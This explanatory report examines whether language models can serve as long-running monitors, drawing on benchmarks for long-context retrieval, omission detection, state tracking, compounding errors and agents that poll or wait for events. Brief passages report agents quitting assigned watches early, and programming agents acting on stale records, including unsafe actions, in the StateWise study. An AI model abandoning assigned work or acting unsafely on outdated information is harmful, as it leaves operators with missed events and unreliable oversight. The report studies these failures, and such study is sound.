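OpenAI used the version with eight instances. Meta does not name its version, but it reports exactly the same two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it presumably used the same one. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) dates that model's release to 3 September and comments that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs. The comment is fair for this kind of lookup, since both companies' newest models in the table lose less than four points when the text doubles in length, while their predecessors lost about 11 and 18.

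The MRCR rows for Anthropic's models are blank in both tables. Anthropic has reported results on GraphWalks, in which the model reads a list of the connections in a large network and has to trace routes through it. According to Agentpedia, an online guide to AI models, Claude Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 to 79.4 out of 100 on one part of this test as the text grew from 256,000 tokens to a million, and the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But a longer text here also means a bigger network, and Hong and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell the effect of length from that of added difficulty.

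An installed model may not match the scores in the table. OpenAI reports the best score each model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. Meta's scores for Muse Spark 1.3 come from its "max" setting. DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* reports that Meta was still withholding that setting for safety tests at launch. Scores from different laboratories may also not be comparable. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) reviewed earlier results and found several versions of both the needle test and MRCR in use, including one at Google that outsiders could not obtain.

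A newer model can retrieve less from long text than the one it replaces. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. If that is right, Opus 4.7 may have declined to answer where Opus 4.6 guessed. Even so, a hospital that upgraded without retesting would have had a system that retrieved much less.

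A score of 98% also leaves most of a monitor's job untested. MRCR questions specify exactly what to find, and the answer is always in the text. A pharmacist's assistant has to notice wrong doses without being asked about them, and most files contain none. In signal detection terms, MRCR has a prevalence of 100%, so it cannot measure a false-alarm rate. Its score averages how closely the model's text matches the right text, which is not quite a hit rate, since a wrong poem about rain can earn some credit for words it shares with the right one.

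Later entries in a real file often override earlier ones, but nothing in the MRCR conversation goes out of date. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder* reports that Meta's MemoryBench test uses conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens, with irrelevant exchanges and details that contradict or update what the model has to remember. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* reports that Muse Wonder Full, a larger Meta model from October 2026, scored 0.86 out of 1 on the company's internal recall tests. If that score comes from MemoryBench, conflicting details in at most 100,000 tokens reduced accuracy more than eight near-identical poems in a million tokens did.

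### Noticing what is missing

Some of the most serious errors are omissions, such as a step a technician skipped or an allergy nobody copied into the new chart. Searching for these is a different problem for a transformer because attention gathers information from tokens that are present, and a missing line has no tokens and so no key to match. The attention weights still have to add up to 1, so a lookup with no good match returns a mix of poor matches instead of nothing.

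Harvey Fu and colleagues built AbsenceBench in 2025 to measure the effect. They gave models a document and a copy from which they had deleted some parts, then asked what was missing. An ordinary file-comparison program does this perfectly. The models worked on poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, on regular number sequences, and on lists of changes to computer code. These are some of the scores, out of 100, that Willison reproduces from the paper:

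| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |

The better models did well on number sequences, perhaps because a gap in 117, 121, 125, 133 breaks a visible rule. Gaps in code changes break no such rule, and no model in Willison's table scored above 40 on them. Reasoning helped somewhat, but the models' reasoning was often longer than the original document.

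Hong and colleagues report that omissions were harder to find in longer documents, though these documents were short by the standards of MRCR. Models that could find a planted sentence in texts many times longer missed omissions in documents of a few hundred lines. Fu and colleagues suggest, as an initial hypothesis, that models miss omissions because a gap gives them nothing to attend to. Their results fit this hypothesis but don't prove it. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Later ones may do much better at finding omissions, as they do on MRCR, but a high MRCR score would not show this because it measures retrieval of text that is present.

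The models in AbsenceBench at least had the complete original to compare with. A monitor checking a patient's chart usually has no such copy and must use general medical knowledge or a checklist to work out what the chart should contain.

### Following an instruction against habit

A watcher may have to ignore an obvious feature and report a less obvious one. Psychologists have studied this since the 1930s with the Stroop task, in which people see the word RED printed in blue and have to say "blue". Reading is so automatic that people answer more slowly when the word and colour disagree, though they can stay accurate through long lists.

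In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the task to language models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had to name, in order, the colours of between one and 40 words in an image. *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, from Neuroscience News, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on mismatched words was 91% with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's held steady up to 20 words and then fell to 24% at 40. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, also reports the initial 91% and a steep drop, but gives lower figures for the longest lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude.

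In the control conditions, accuracy stayed excellent when words and colours matched, and was almost perfect when the models named the colours of strings of X's. The models could therefore see the colours and keep their place in a long list. They failed when they had to keep ignoring the word, and went back to reading it. When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero.

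Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control, the ability to override a habit to pursue a goal. They argue that attention can only make the habitual answer less likely, whereas a person can block it. Both accounts describe tests of models only, so the claim about people seems to rest on the task's long history. Patel and colleagues also concede that more training would probably let models handle longer lists, and that few other tasks set such a strong habit against the instructions.

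GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, but neither account mentions a model released in 2026. Some models could write and run a short program to analyse the image, and when they did, they tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel regards this as cheating because the aim was to measure self-control. An engineer who only needs the colours of 40 warning lights would regard it as the right way to do the job, provided the model does it every time, but Dolan quotes Patel as saying that a few models were inconsistent about this.

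### Is "fatigue" the right word?

All the tests so far concern long inputs. Models can also deteriorate as they write, which is what Marwah and colleagues set out to measure. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals, each on a scale from 0 to 1, after every token:

FI = 0.40A + 0.35E + 0.25D

A rises as the model's attention to its original prompt falls. E rises when the model's probabilities for the next word become too concentrated on a few options or too widely spread. D measures how far the model's internal state has moved since the end of the prompt.

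In tests on one set of questions, the index separated the most repetitive quarter of texts from the rest almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.98. But repetitive text consists of predictable words, which E measures almost directly, and E alone scored 0.95. Attention, the signal with the greatest weight, scored 0.31 alone, which is worse than guessing.

The experiments were also small. The nine models had between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the main tests used one with 2.7 billion. No text was longer than 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. Marwah and colleagues validated the index only as a detector of repetition, so a text with a low value may still contain factual errors or missed instructions. The index needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell models over the internet may not provide. It also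 climbs steeply over the first five tokens and only slowly after that, which is an odd pattern for fatigue.

Marwah and colleagues call "fatigue" an intentional analogy, but other evidence suggests it is a poor one for long inputs. If a model tired, it would miss more near the end of a text, as Mackworth's observers did near the end of a watch. Hong and colleagues tried their hidden sentence in 11 positions and found no notable difference. The total amount of text and the number of similar passages in it did matter. The closest human parallel is probably memory interference, as when someone who parks in the same garage every day cannot remember today's space.

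The errors models make in long outputs look somewhat more like fatigue. Hong and colleagues also asked models to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repetitions, such as a single "apples" in a run of "apple". Models put the different word in the right place most often when it came early, and some eventually produced gibberish or text about needing a break. A model's earlier errors can also lead to further errors, and this problem grows when agents work through many steps.

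Even if a language model misses more as the text gets longer, a pause would not help. Clearing the context removes the decline at once. No break restores a person who has been awake all night that quickly.

### Shorter inputs and fresh starts

A rule limiting baggage screeners to 20 minutes could therefore be adapted for language models by limiting tokens instead of minutes. If GPT-4o had received the 40 words in the Stroop test as eight lists of five, and had done as well on each as it did on other lists of five, it would have named about 91% of the mismatched colours correctly instead of 15% or fewer.

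Cutting out irrelevant material helps in the same way, and Savinov recommends it, but someone has to know what is irrelevant. In the chat histories that Hong and colleagues used, the test's creators had already marked the 300 tokens that mattered, so the result shows the most that trimming could achieve. A monitor would have to find those tokens itself, which is most of its job. An easier method is to ask the model to copy out the relevant passages before it answers, which puts them close together in a short stretch of text. Willison notes that Anthropic recommends this for long documents, along with putting the question after the documents.

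Summarising older text when the context window fills up can lose important details. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative for its programming tool Codex. The model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. However, it will recover a missing detail only if something prompts it to search.

Splitting a file can hide errors that depend on facts in different pieces. For example, one piece may contain a drug dose and another the kidney test that makes the dose dangerous. Splitting also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each piece has a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless file split into 100 pieces has a 63% chance of at least one. One compromise is to have the model extract the doses, test results and dates from each piece, then check the much shorter combined list in a single call. This check can connect facts from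 distant pages, but it cannot recover anything the model failed to extract.

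## Can language models keep track of details that keep changing?

Suppose a shift at a chemical plant begins with valves 1 and 2 open and valve 3 closed. An operator closes valve 1 at 09:10. A colleague opens valve 3 at 10:40, then reopens valve 1 and closes valve 2 at 13:05. To work out that valves 1 and 3 are open at 14:00, a person or AI system has to account for every change. This is called state tracking, and a monitor needs it because whether a reading is normal can depend on the current state of the plant. Flow through valve 2 was expected all morning, but at 14:00 it suggests a leak.

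Language models are very good at finding an object's latest position in a log, but most are poor at keeping running totals unless they can write down their working. The last entry about a valve gives its position, whatever happened before. But if the log for a tank records only what went in and out, the level depends on every entry since someone last measured it, and overlooking one delivery makes all later totals wrong.

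### A comparison with people

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared people and models on the same short stories about someone tidying a room. In the simplest, a character puts a book in a basket. In the most complex stories that people read, she puts a postcard in a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The question could be about any of the three objects.

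The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers online. Each answered 36 questions about where an object was, half by typing the place and half by choosing between two options.

| | Simplest stories | Most complex stories |
|---|---|---|
| People, typing the answer | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| People, choosing between two | 89.0% | 76.0% |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters each, scored close to 100% throughout. They also read more complex stories, which the researchers did not give to people because a pilot had shown that tracking three objects was already demanding. On the two-option questions, even a model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people.

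People's odds of answering correctly fell by about a third with each added level of complexity. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of things to follow. The models' accuracy hardly changed when the stories used invented words or put a volcano in a drawer, so they were not just guessing from which objects usually go in which containers.

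The conditions favoured the models. People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to read the question and answer it, which left little time for notes, whereas a model has access to the whole text while it answers. Drożdż and Heilbron chose these limits to measure ordinary reading. The readers were paid volunteers with no training in monitoring. However, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task (seven people on the typed questions and five on the others), which can only have raised the human averages.

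The stories were also only a few sentences long, and the last sentence about an object's move always gave the answer. The experiment is good evidence that models beat people at remembering a handful of locations after one quick reading, but an operator with a logbook and a display of valve positions does not have to rely on memory that way. Drożdż and Heilbron cite a 2025 study in which much larger models did worse than people at finding plot holes in longer stories. That task requires noticing when a new event contradicts an earlier one, which is closer to a monitor's job.

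### Running totals

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (*WMIP*, 2026) tested 18 models on keeping track of changing totals. In one question, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, who then loses 2 and later another 3. The model must reply with only Leo's final number of points, which is 12.

The models were right 84.9% of the time with a single change, 31.7% on average with three to seven changes, and 0.8% with 100 changes. When the researchers repeated the three-to-seven-change questions but told the models to work step by step and gave them room to do so, accuracy rose to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models answered all 60 questions correctly.

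Some of the low scores are weak evidence about tracking ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because its replies hit the length limit before it gave an answer, and it scored 60 out of 60 when it was allowed longer replies. But GPT-5.2, which kept to the format, got 56 of the 60 short questions right without written steps and only 21 of 140 questions with 10 to 100 changes.

In another part of the test, each change simply replaced an old value, such as a colour or location, with a new one. The models averaged 90.0% there without written steps, compared with 34.1% when they had to keep a count of meetings. Hou and colleagues warn that the two kinds of question also differ in other ways, but the gap is what we would expect if models are good at looking up the latest entry and bad at adding up many entries.

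Counting identical items is an extreme case of this difficulty. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, showed 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. They added one item at a time and recorded the length at which each model stopped usually giving the exact count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The median limit rose 1.6-fold from older to newer models, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

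Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit and then collapsed, typically over a stretch about a tenth as long as the limit. Many wrong answers beyond that point were round numbers, and some were off by exactly 100. The limit also depended on trivial details. One model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Reasoning first did not help models count. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used about 224 times as much text. On a task about objects swapping places, reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow more swaps, by a median factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what a written note can refer to. "The red ball is now in the box" remains useful later, but "50 so far" doesn't help a model that cannot tell which of the identical letters was the fiftieth, whereas a person would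 mark that letter with a pencil.

To find where models lose the count, the researchers examined the internal workings of six open models, which process text through a series of layers. A simple formula could estimate the count from the numbers inside each layer they checked. Beyond a model's limit, the estimate from the early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose. The model therefore still held rough information about the count but did not turn it into an answer.

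They also replaced the internal numbers for the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length. In one model, this made the count continue from the other row's total in 10 of 13 cases. They tried the same swap between stories about moving objects in only one model, where it shifted the reported locations towards those of the other story, but less reliably. These results hint that counting and object tracking share some mechanisms.

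Entries in a plant's log are rarely identical. Times and serial numbers distinguish them, so a note can refer to a particular entry. A short program can also count any number of alarms exactly, though the test did not let models use such tools. But an engineer who pastes in 300 identical alarm messages without times and asks a model how many there are cannot rely on the reply.

### How small errors add up

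Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 gives the length it completes 99% of the time, which matters more in safety-critical work.

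| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the task it can complete ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that is 99.9% accurate on each log entry could keep a running total correct through only ten entries if it had to succeed 99 times out of 100. Errors build up less when the monitor tracks valve positions, because an error about valve 1 disappears once the model correctly reads the next entry about that valve.

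*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step was a simple calculation on earlier results, such as "subtract the second result from the third". Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

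The formula predicts a far steeper drop. If 63% of five-step procedures succeed, each step is about 91% reliable, and a procedure of 95 steps should succeed 0.02% of the time. The observed 20% is probably higher because it averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard arithmetic. Weak models fail within a few steps, and most of the successes at 95 steps come from models that are much more than 91% reliable per step.

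Many of the failures had causes other than miscalculation. As procedures grew from shortest to longest, the share of replies containing an answer fell by about 25 points, and models skipped more steps. They almost never corrected a wrong first answer. Skipped steps are the more serious problem for monitoring because staff can't see them, whereas they would notice a missing answer. Panda and colleagues did not test commercial models or allow tools, and some of their multiplications produced numbers with more than 190 digits, which control rooms don't need.

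### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that a model is as reliable on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn of the conversation, it gets one of the words, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the new total.

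All but the smallest of seven open models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could have fallen partly because the text kept getting longer. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost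 perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

A likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so it is more likely to make a mistake in the next entry when the record is already full of mistakes than when the record is correct.

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, earlier errors no longer lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, and the models' written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers from the list at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.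 All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may be able to add more.

Earlier mistakes also affect later accuracy outside this artificial task. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that errors early in a long answer make later statements less accurate, independently of length, and that inserting errors lowers accuracy more than correcting them raises it. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs from three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgments are subjective.

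A model can also carry an old error forward while doing every new step correctly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, process 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one record number in the history by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs without correcting it.

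Flagging repeated codes is the part of this task most like a human watch. The model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first 200 steps and 39 of 3,740 in the next 200. It missed recent repeats no more often than before, but it often missed codes that had last appeared 150 steps earlier. Human watchers usually raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on, whereas this model raised more. Serval's design cannot show whether the cause was time, the length of the text or the number of codes to remember.

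In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how well a model keeps track of changing numbers when software does the arithmetic. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash, a code derived from a piece of text, through 196 software calls. The model had to copy four numbers of up to ten digits from each call to the next and rearrange them after every round. A single wrong digit would spoil the result. The model produced the correct hash in 21 of the 34 runs (62%) that it finished with one provider, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per call. At 99% accuracy per call, it would have succeeded 14% of the time. In Panda and colleagues' test, where the same model had no tools and often answered without writing out the steps, its score fell by more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps.

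Another 71 runs with that provider never produced a hash, because the model stopped early or got stuck in a loop, or because the researchers abandoned the run. The biggest factor was whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without this, the model usually failed within 24 calls, even when the same words appeared in its ordinary replies instead. Not every provider's software returns the reasoning, so a hospital or power station could get very different results from the same model depending on which provider runs it.

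### Logbooks and checklists for models

Pilots read from a checklist, and plant operators record valve changes in a shift log, so that neither has to rely on memory. A language model can keep a similar log by writing out its steps, and the increase from 31.7% to 88.0% in Hou and colleagues' test shows how much this can help.

A log is useful only if it contains the fact needed later. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had four models store and recall values while the software kept only the most recent ones available. When a model needed a value that was gone, it answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Accuracy was 100% when the missing value was restored and 0% when an irrelevant value of the same length was added instead. In one run of 64 additions, the model made 19 errors because a number was missing and 26 more because it correctly added numbers that were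 already wrong.

All four models scored 26 to 33 percentage points higher when they stored values under labels than when they wrote free-text notes. A printed log sheet with a box for each reading works on the same principle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% when it chose which values to keep, compared with 66% when the software kept the most recently used ones. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, choosing lowered the score from 62% to 44%.

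The safest way to log valve positions and tank levels is to have an ordinary database do it instead of the model, because a database can apply each change exactly and give the model the current state whenever it needs it. Serval tested a similar approach. Irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in all 20 runs. In a later experiment with the same kind of disruption, 15 of 20 runs went wrong without help, but none did when the software stated the correct count before each record. A reminder also corrected the count that was 10 too high, usually at the next step.

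Re-reading the instructions, as a pilot re-reads a checklist, worked less well. When Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within 25 steps in every run. Listing the codes it had already seen reduced these mistakes but made it lose count. These results come from one small model without reasoning, and larger ones may do better, but they show that a reminder can worsen performance on one part of a task while improving it on another. Asking a model to check its own previous totals does not reliably help either. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, this helped some models at first but then used up their context windows sooner, while others made new arithmetic errors as they checked.

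Software can remove a model's earlier mistakes from its context, whereas people cannot forget theirs on purpose. Sinha and colleagues' models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the last few turns, because the latest total contained everything needed for the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. Its system solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system used a separate model call for each move, included only the information needed for that move, and repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other.

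If each call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the vote goes wrong is

1 / [1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ]

With p at 99%, the chance of completing all the moves is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most common one. If most calls overlooked the same warning sign, voting would lower accuracy, as it did with the students who voted on blood cells. The puzzle also gives a complete description of its state, whereas a monitor may not know which details will matter later.

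*LEAD* (2026) reports that separating steps improves reliability more than shortening the text alone. It adds a short look ahead after each step, because a model that works on each step in complete isolation has too little information to notice an error. *You don't need long context* (2026) finds that leading models lose little or no accuracy on many long tasks when the software condenses their context often. Their performance did not collapse on long programming tasks even when each context held at most one action.

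In *EdgeBench* (2026), by contrast, files and notes did not fully make up for a smaller context window. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for 12 hours, with the same kinds of files and notes whether its context window was 200,000 tokens or a million. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher at the end.

Models, like people, can also rely on a log that is out of date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with programming agents and found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept acting on old information despite signs that it no longer applied. In 150 test cases built for the study, an ordinary agent acted correctly 38.7% of the time when the stored records contained errors.

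Their remedy is software that finds which records a planned action depends on by changing them one at a time and seeing whether the plan changes. It then checks those records against the actual system, or asks the developer about matters that only a person can settle, and corrects the log before the agent plans again. With these checks, the agent acted correctly in 93.3% of cases and took no unsafe actions. A careful plant operator does something similar before starting a pump, by comparing the logged position of valve 2 with its sensor or sending someone to look at it.

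## Can AI systems watch for hours and act when something happens?

In the tests described so far, the models received their material all at once or one record after another. On a real watch, an hour may pass before anything happens, and nobody tells the watcher when to look. Language models do not watch by default. They run only when software calls them, so between calls they cannot notice a change the way a nurse may notice a change in a monitor's beep while doing something else.

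Some products that seem to watch continuously have the same limitation. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the video-call assistant in Doubao, a Chinese chatbot app. According to the public documentation, while nobody is speaking the server stores incoming video without analyzing it, so the app has to request an analysis every few seconds. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* reports that typical voice assistants also take in nothing new while they are talking.

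Engineers can use a model as a monitor in three ways. Software can call it at fixed intervals (polling), call it when a simpler detector picks something up (triggering), or feed it a constant flow of images or text (streaming).

### Checking at fixed intervals

OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, normally calls its model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code, which the software discards.

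If the model checks every 30 minutes, the next check comes an average of 15 minutes after an event begins. An event that ends before then without leaving a trace may be missed. If an event lasts d minutes and checks come every T minutes, the chance that a check catches it is d/T, as long as d is shorter than T. A five-minute drop in pressure would have a one in six chance of being caught. Checking every five minutes would catch it but require six times as many checks.

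The cost also depends on how much the model rereads. By OpenClaw's estimate, a check uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 checks a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens with the history and at most 240,000 without it. But a fresh session doesn't include the results of the last check, so the model can't detect that the pressure has dropped unless the software has saved the earlier reading.

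If an agent keeps every check in its context and rereads them all each time, n checks of k tokens each require

k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per check and a check every ten seconds, ten minutes of watching takes 1.8 million tokens and 40 minutes takes 29 million. Watching for four times as long costs nearly 16 times as much, unless the software reuses earlier calculations or trims the history.

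Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, from October 2025, describes agents that either gave up after a few checks or checked so often that they filled their context windows. Its remedy, SentinelStep, sets the time between checks to suit the task and adjusts it as the task goes on. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and restores that state for each later one, so the context does not grow. In early tests, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks, though the agents still failed most of the time.

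### Waking the model when something changes

In a triggered system, a simple program monitors continuously and runs the model only when it detects something. Anthropic (2026) added such a tool to Claude Code, its programming agent. For example, a background program can follow a log and pass new events to the model as they occur. The system uses almost no computing power during quiet periods, but the model never receives events that the program misses.

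*SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with polling, using ten simulated web services, including email, a calendar and a stock-trading site, with ten tasks for each. Scripted events unfold over ten minutes. In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share price reaches $520. In another 42 it also has to act, such as by opening chats to look for a file or by applying for a job. In the remaining 20 the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

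The agents worked from screenshots of a web browser. Some had a "sleep" tool that paused them for a chosen number of seconds. Others had a "wait" tool that waited for a condition they specified, such as the arrival of a new email. Every second, this tool compared the text of the page with an earlier copy. It called the model to check whether the condition was true only when it found new text.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that can run on local hardware.

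| Model and tool | All 100 tasks | Event never comes | Watch only | Watch and act | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait | 75% | 95% | 92% | 50% | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 70% | 76% | 60% | $1.17 |
| GPT-4o, wait | 48% | 95% | 63% | 12% | $0.13 |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 100% | 53% | 14% | $0.29 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait | 48% | 95% | 50% | 24% | $0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 49% | 95% | 39% | 36% | $0.02 |

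GPT-4o's perfect score on the tasks without an event is weak evidence that it can keep watch, because an agent that never reported anything would get the same score. With the same sleep tool, GPT-4o reported only about half of the events in the watch-only tasks.

GPT-5.4 had a different problem, which was that it sometimes stopped watching too early. It did this in six of the 20 tasks without an event when it had the sleep tool, and in one when it had the wait tool. The logs show that it sometimes ended the watch with a message that it had not found the target. The scoring counts this as a false alarm, even though the model had not mistaken anything for the target.

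The wait tool made GPT-5.4 better at watching but worse at tasks that also required action. This is probably because the tool reads only the open page, while in many of these tasks the event is inside a message that the agent has to open.

### Longer waits

Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the scripts down so that tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, and tested GPT-5.4 again.

| GPT-5.4, tasks of up to 40 minutes | Wait tool | Sleep tool |
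|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

Success was lower than on the ten-minute tasks, by 6 points with the wait tool and 12 with the sleep tool. The drop resembles a vigilance decrement but has different causes. Most failures with the sleep tool happened because the agent stopped watching before the event. Agents usually slept for only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so during a long wait they had to decide many times whether to continue. If an agent has a 1% chance of quitting at each check, it has a 55% chance of still watching after 60 checks and a 9% chance after 240. The short sleeps also explain the cost, which reached $31.15 for one task.

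The wait tool gives the model fewer chances to quit. When agents using it failed, it was more often because they missed the event and were still waiting when the simulation ended. Early quitting would probably be easier to fix in a control room, because software can restart an agent that stops, but nothing alerts operators when an agent misses an event.

Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so the results cannot show whether a person would do better. None of the tasks is safety-critical either. Nearly all the events leave a lasting trace, such as an email that stays in the inbox, so an agent that looks a minute late can still find it, whereas Mackworth's double jumps were gone in a moment. The scoring is also generous on watch-only tasks, which count as a success if the agent reports at any time after the event, even by a lucky guess.

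Models newer than GPT-5.4 may be better at waiting. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues note that, among earlier models, GPT-5 completed none of the time-dependent tasks in a related test, Gaia2, and the best model completed 8.5%.

### What a trigger can guarantee

In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, Wang (2026) proves an upper limit on the share of events that one kind of detector can miss. At each moment, the detector gives a probability u that something critical is happening, and the software calls the language model only if u is above a threshold θ. The proof assumes that these probabilities are accurate to within ε. For example, if ε is 0.005, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the moments that the detector puts at 1% are critical.

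Whenever the software does not call the model, u is at most θ, so the true probability of a critical event is at most θ + ε. The share of all moments that are both critical and missed therefore cannot exceed θ + ε either. Dividing by p, the share of moments that are critical, gives the miss rate:

miss rate ≤ (θ + ε)/p

Suppose that 2% of moments are critical and the software calls the model whenever the detector's probability is above 1%. If ε is 0.005, the limit is (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02, or 75%, even though the threshold looks strict.

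A detector can miss that many. If 200 of 10,000 moments are critical, a detector might recognise 51 of them with certainty. The other 149 are among 9,949 moments that look alike, and the detector gives each of those a 1% chance of being critical. The true figure is 149 in 9,949, or 1.5%, so the detector is as accurate as the proof requires. But the software never calls the model for any of those moments, so the system misses 149 of the 200 critical ones.

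Most detectors will do better than this worst case, but the formula does not guarantee it. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% when 2% of moments are critical, the sum of θ and ε must not exceed 0.001. If 1.5% of moments or fewer are critical, the original settings guarantee nothing about the miss rate.

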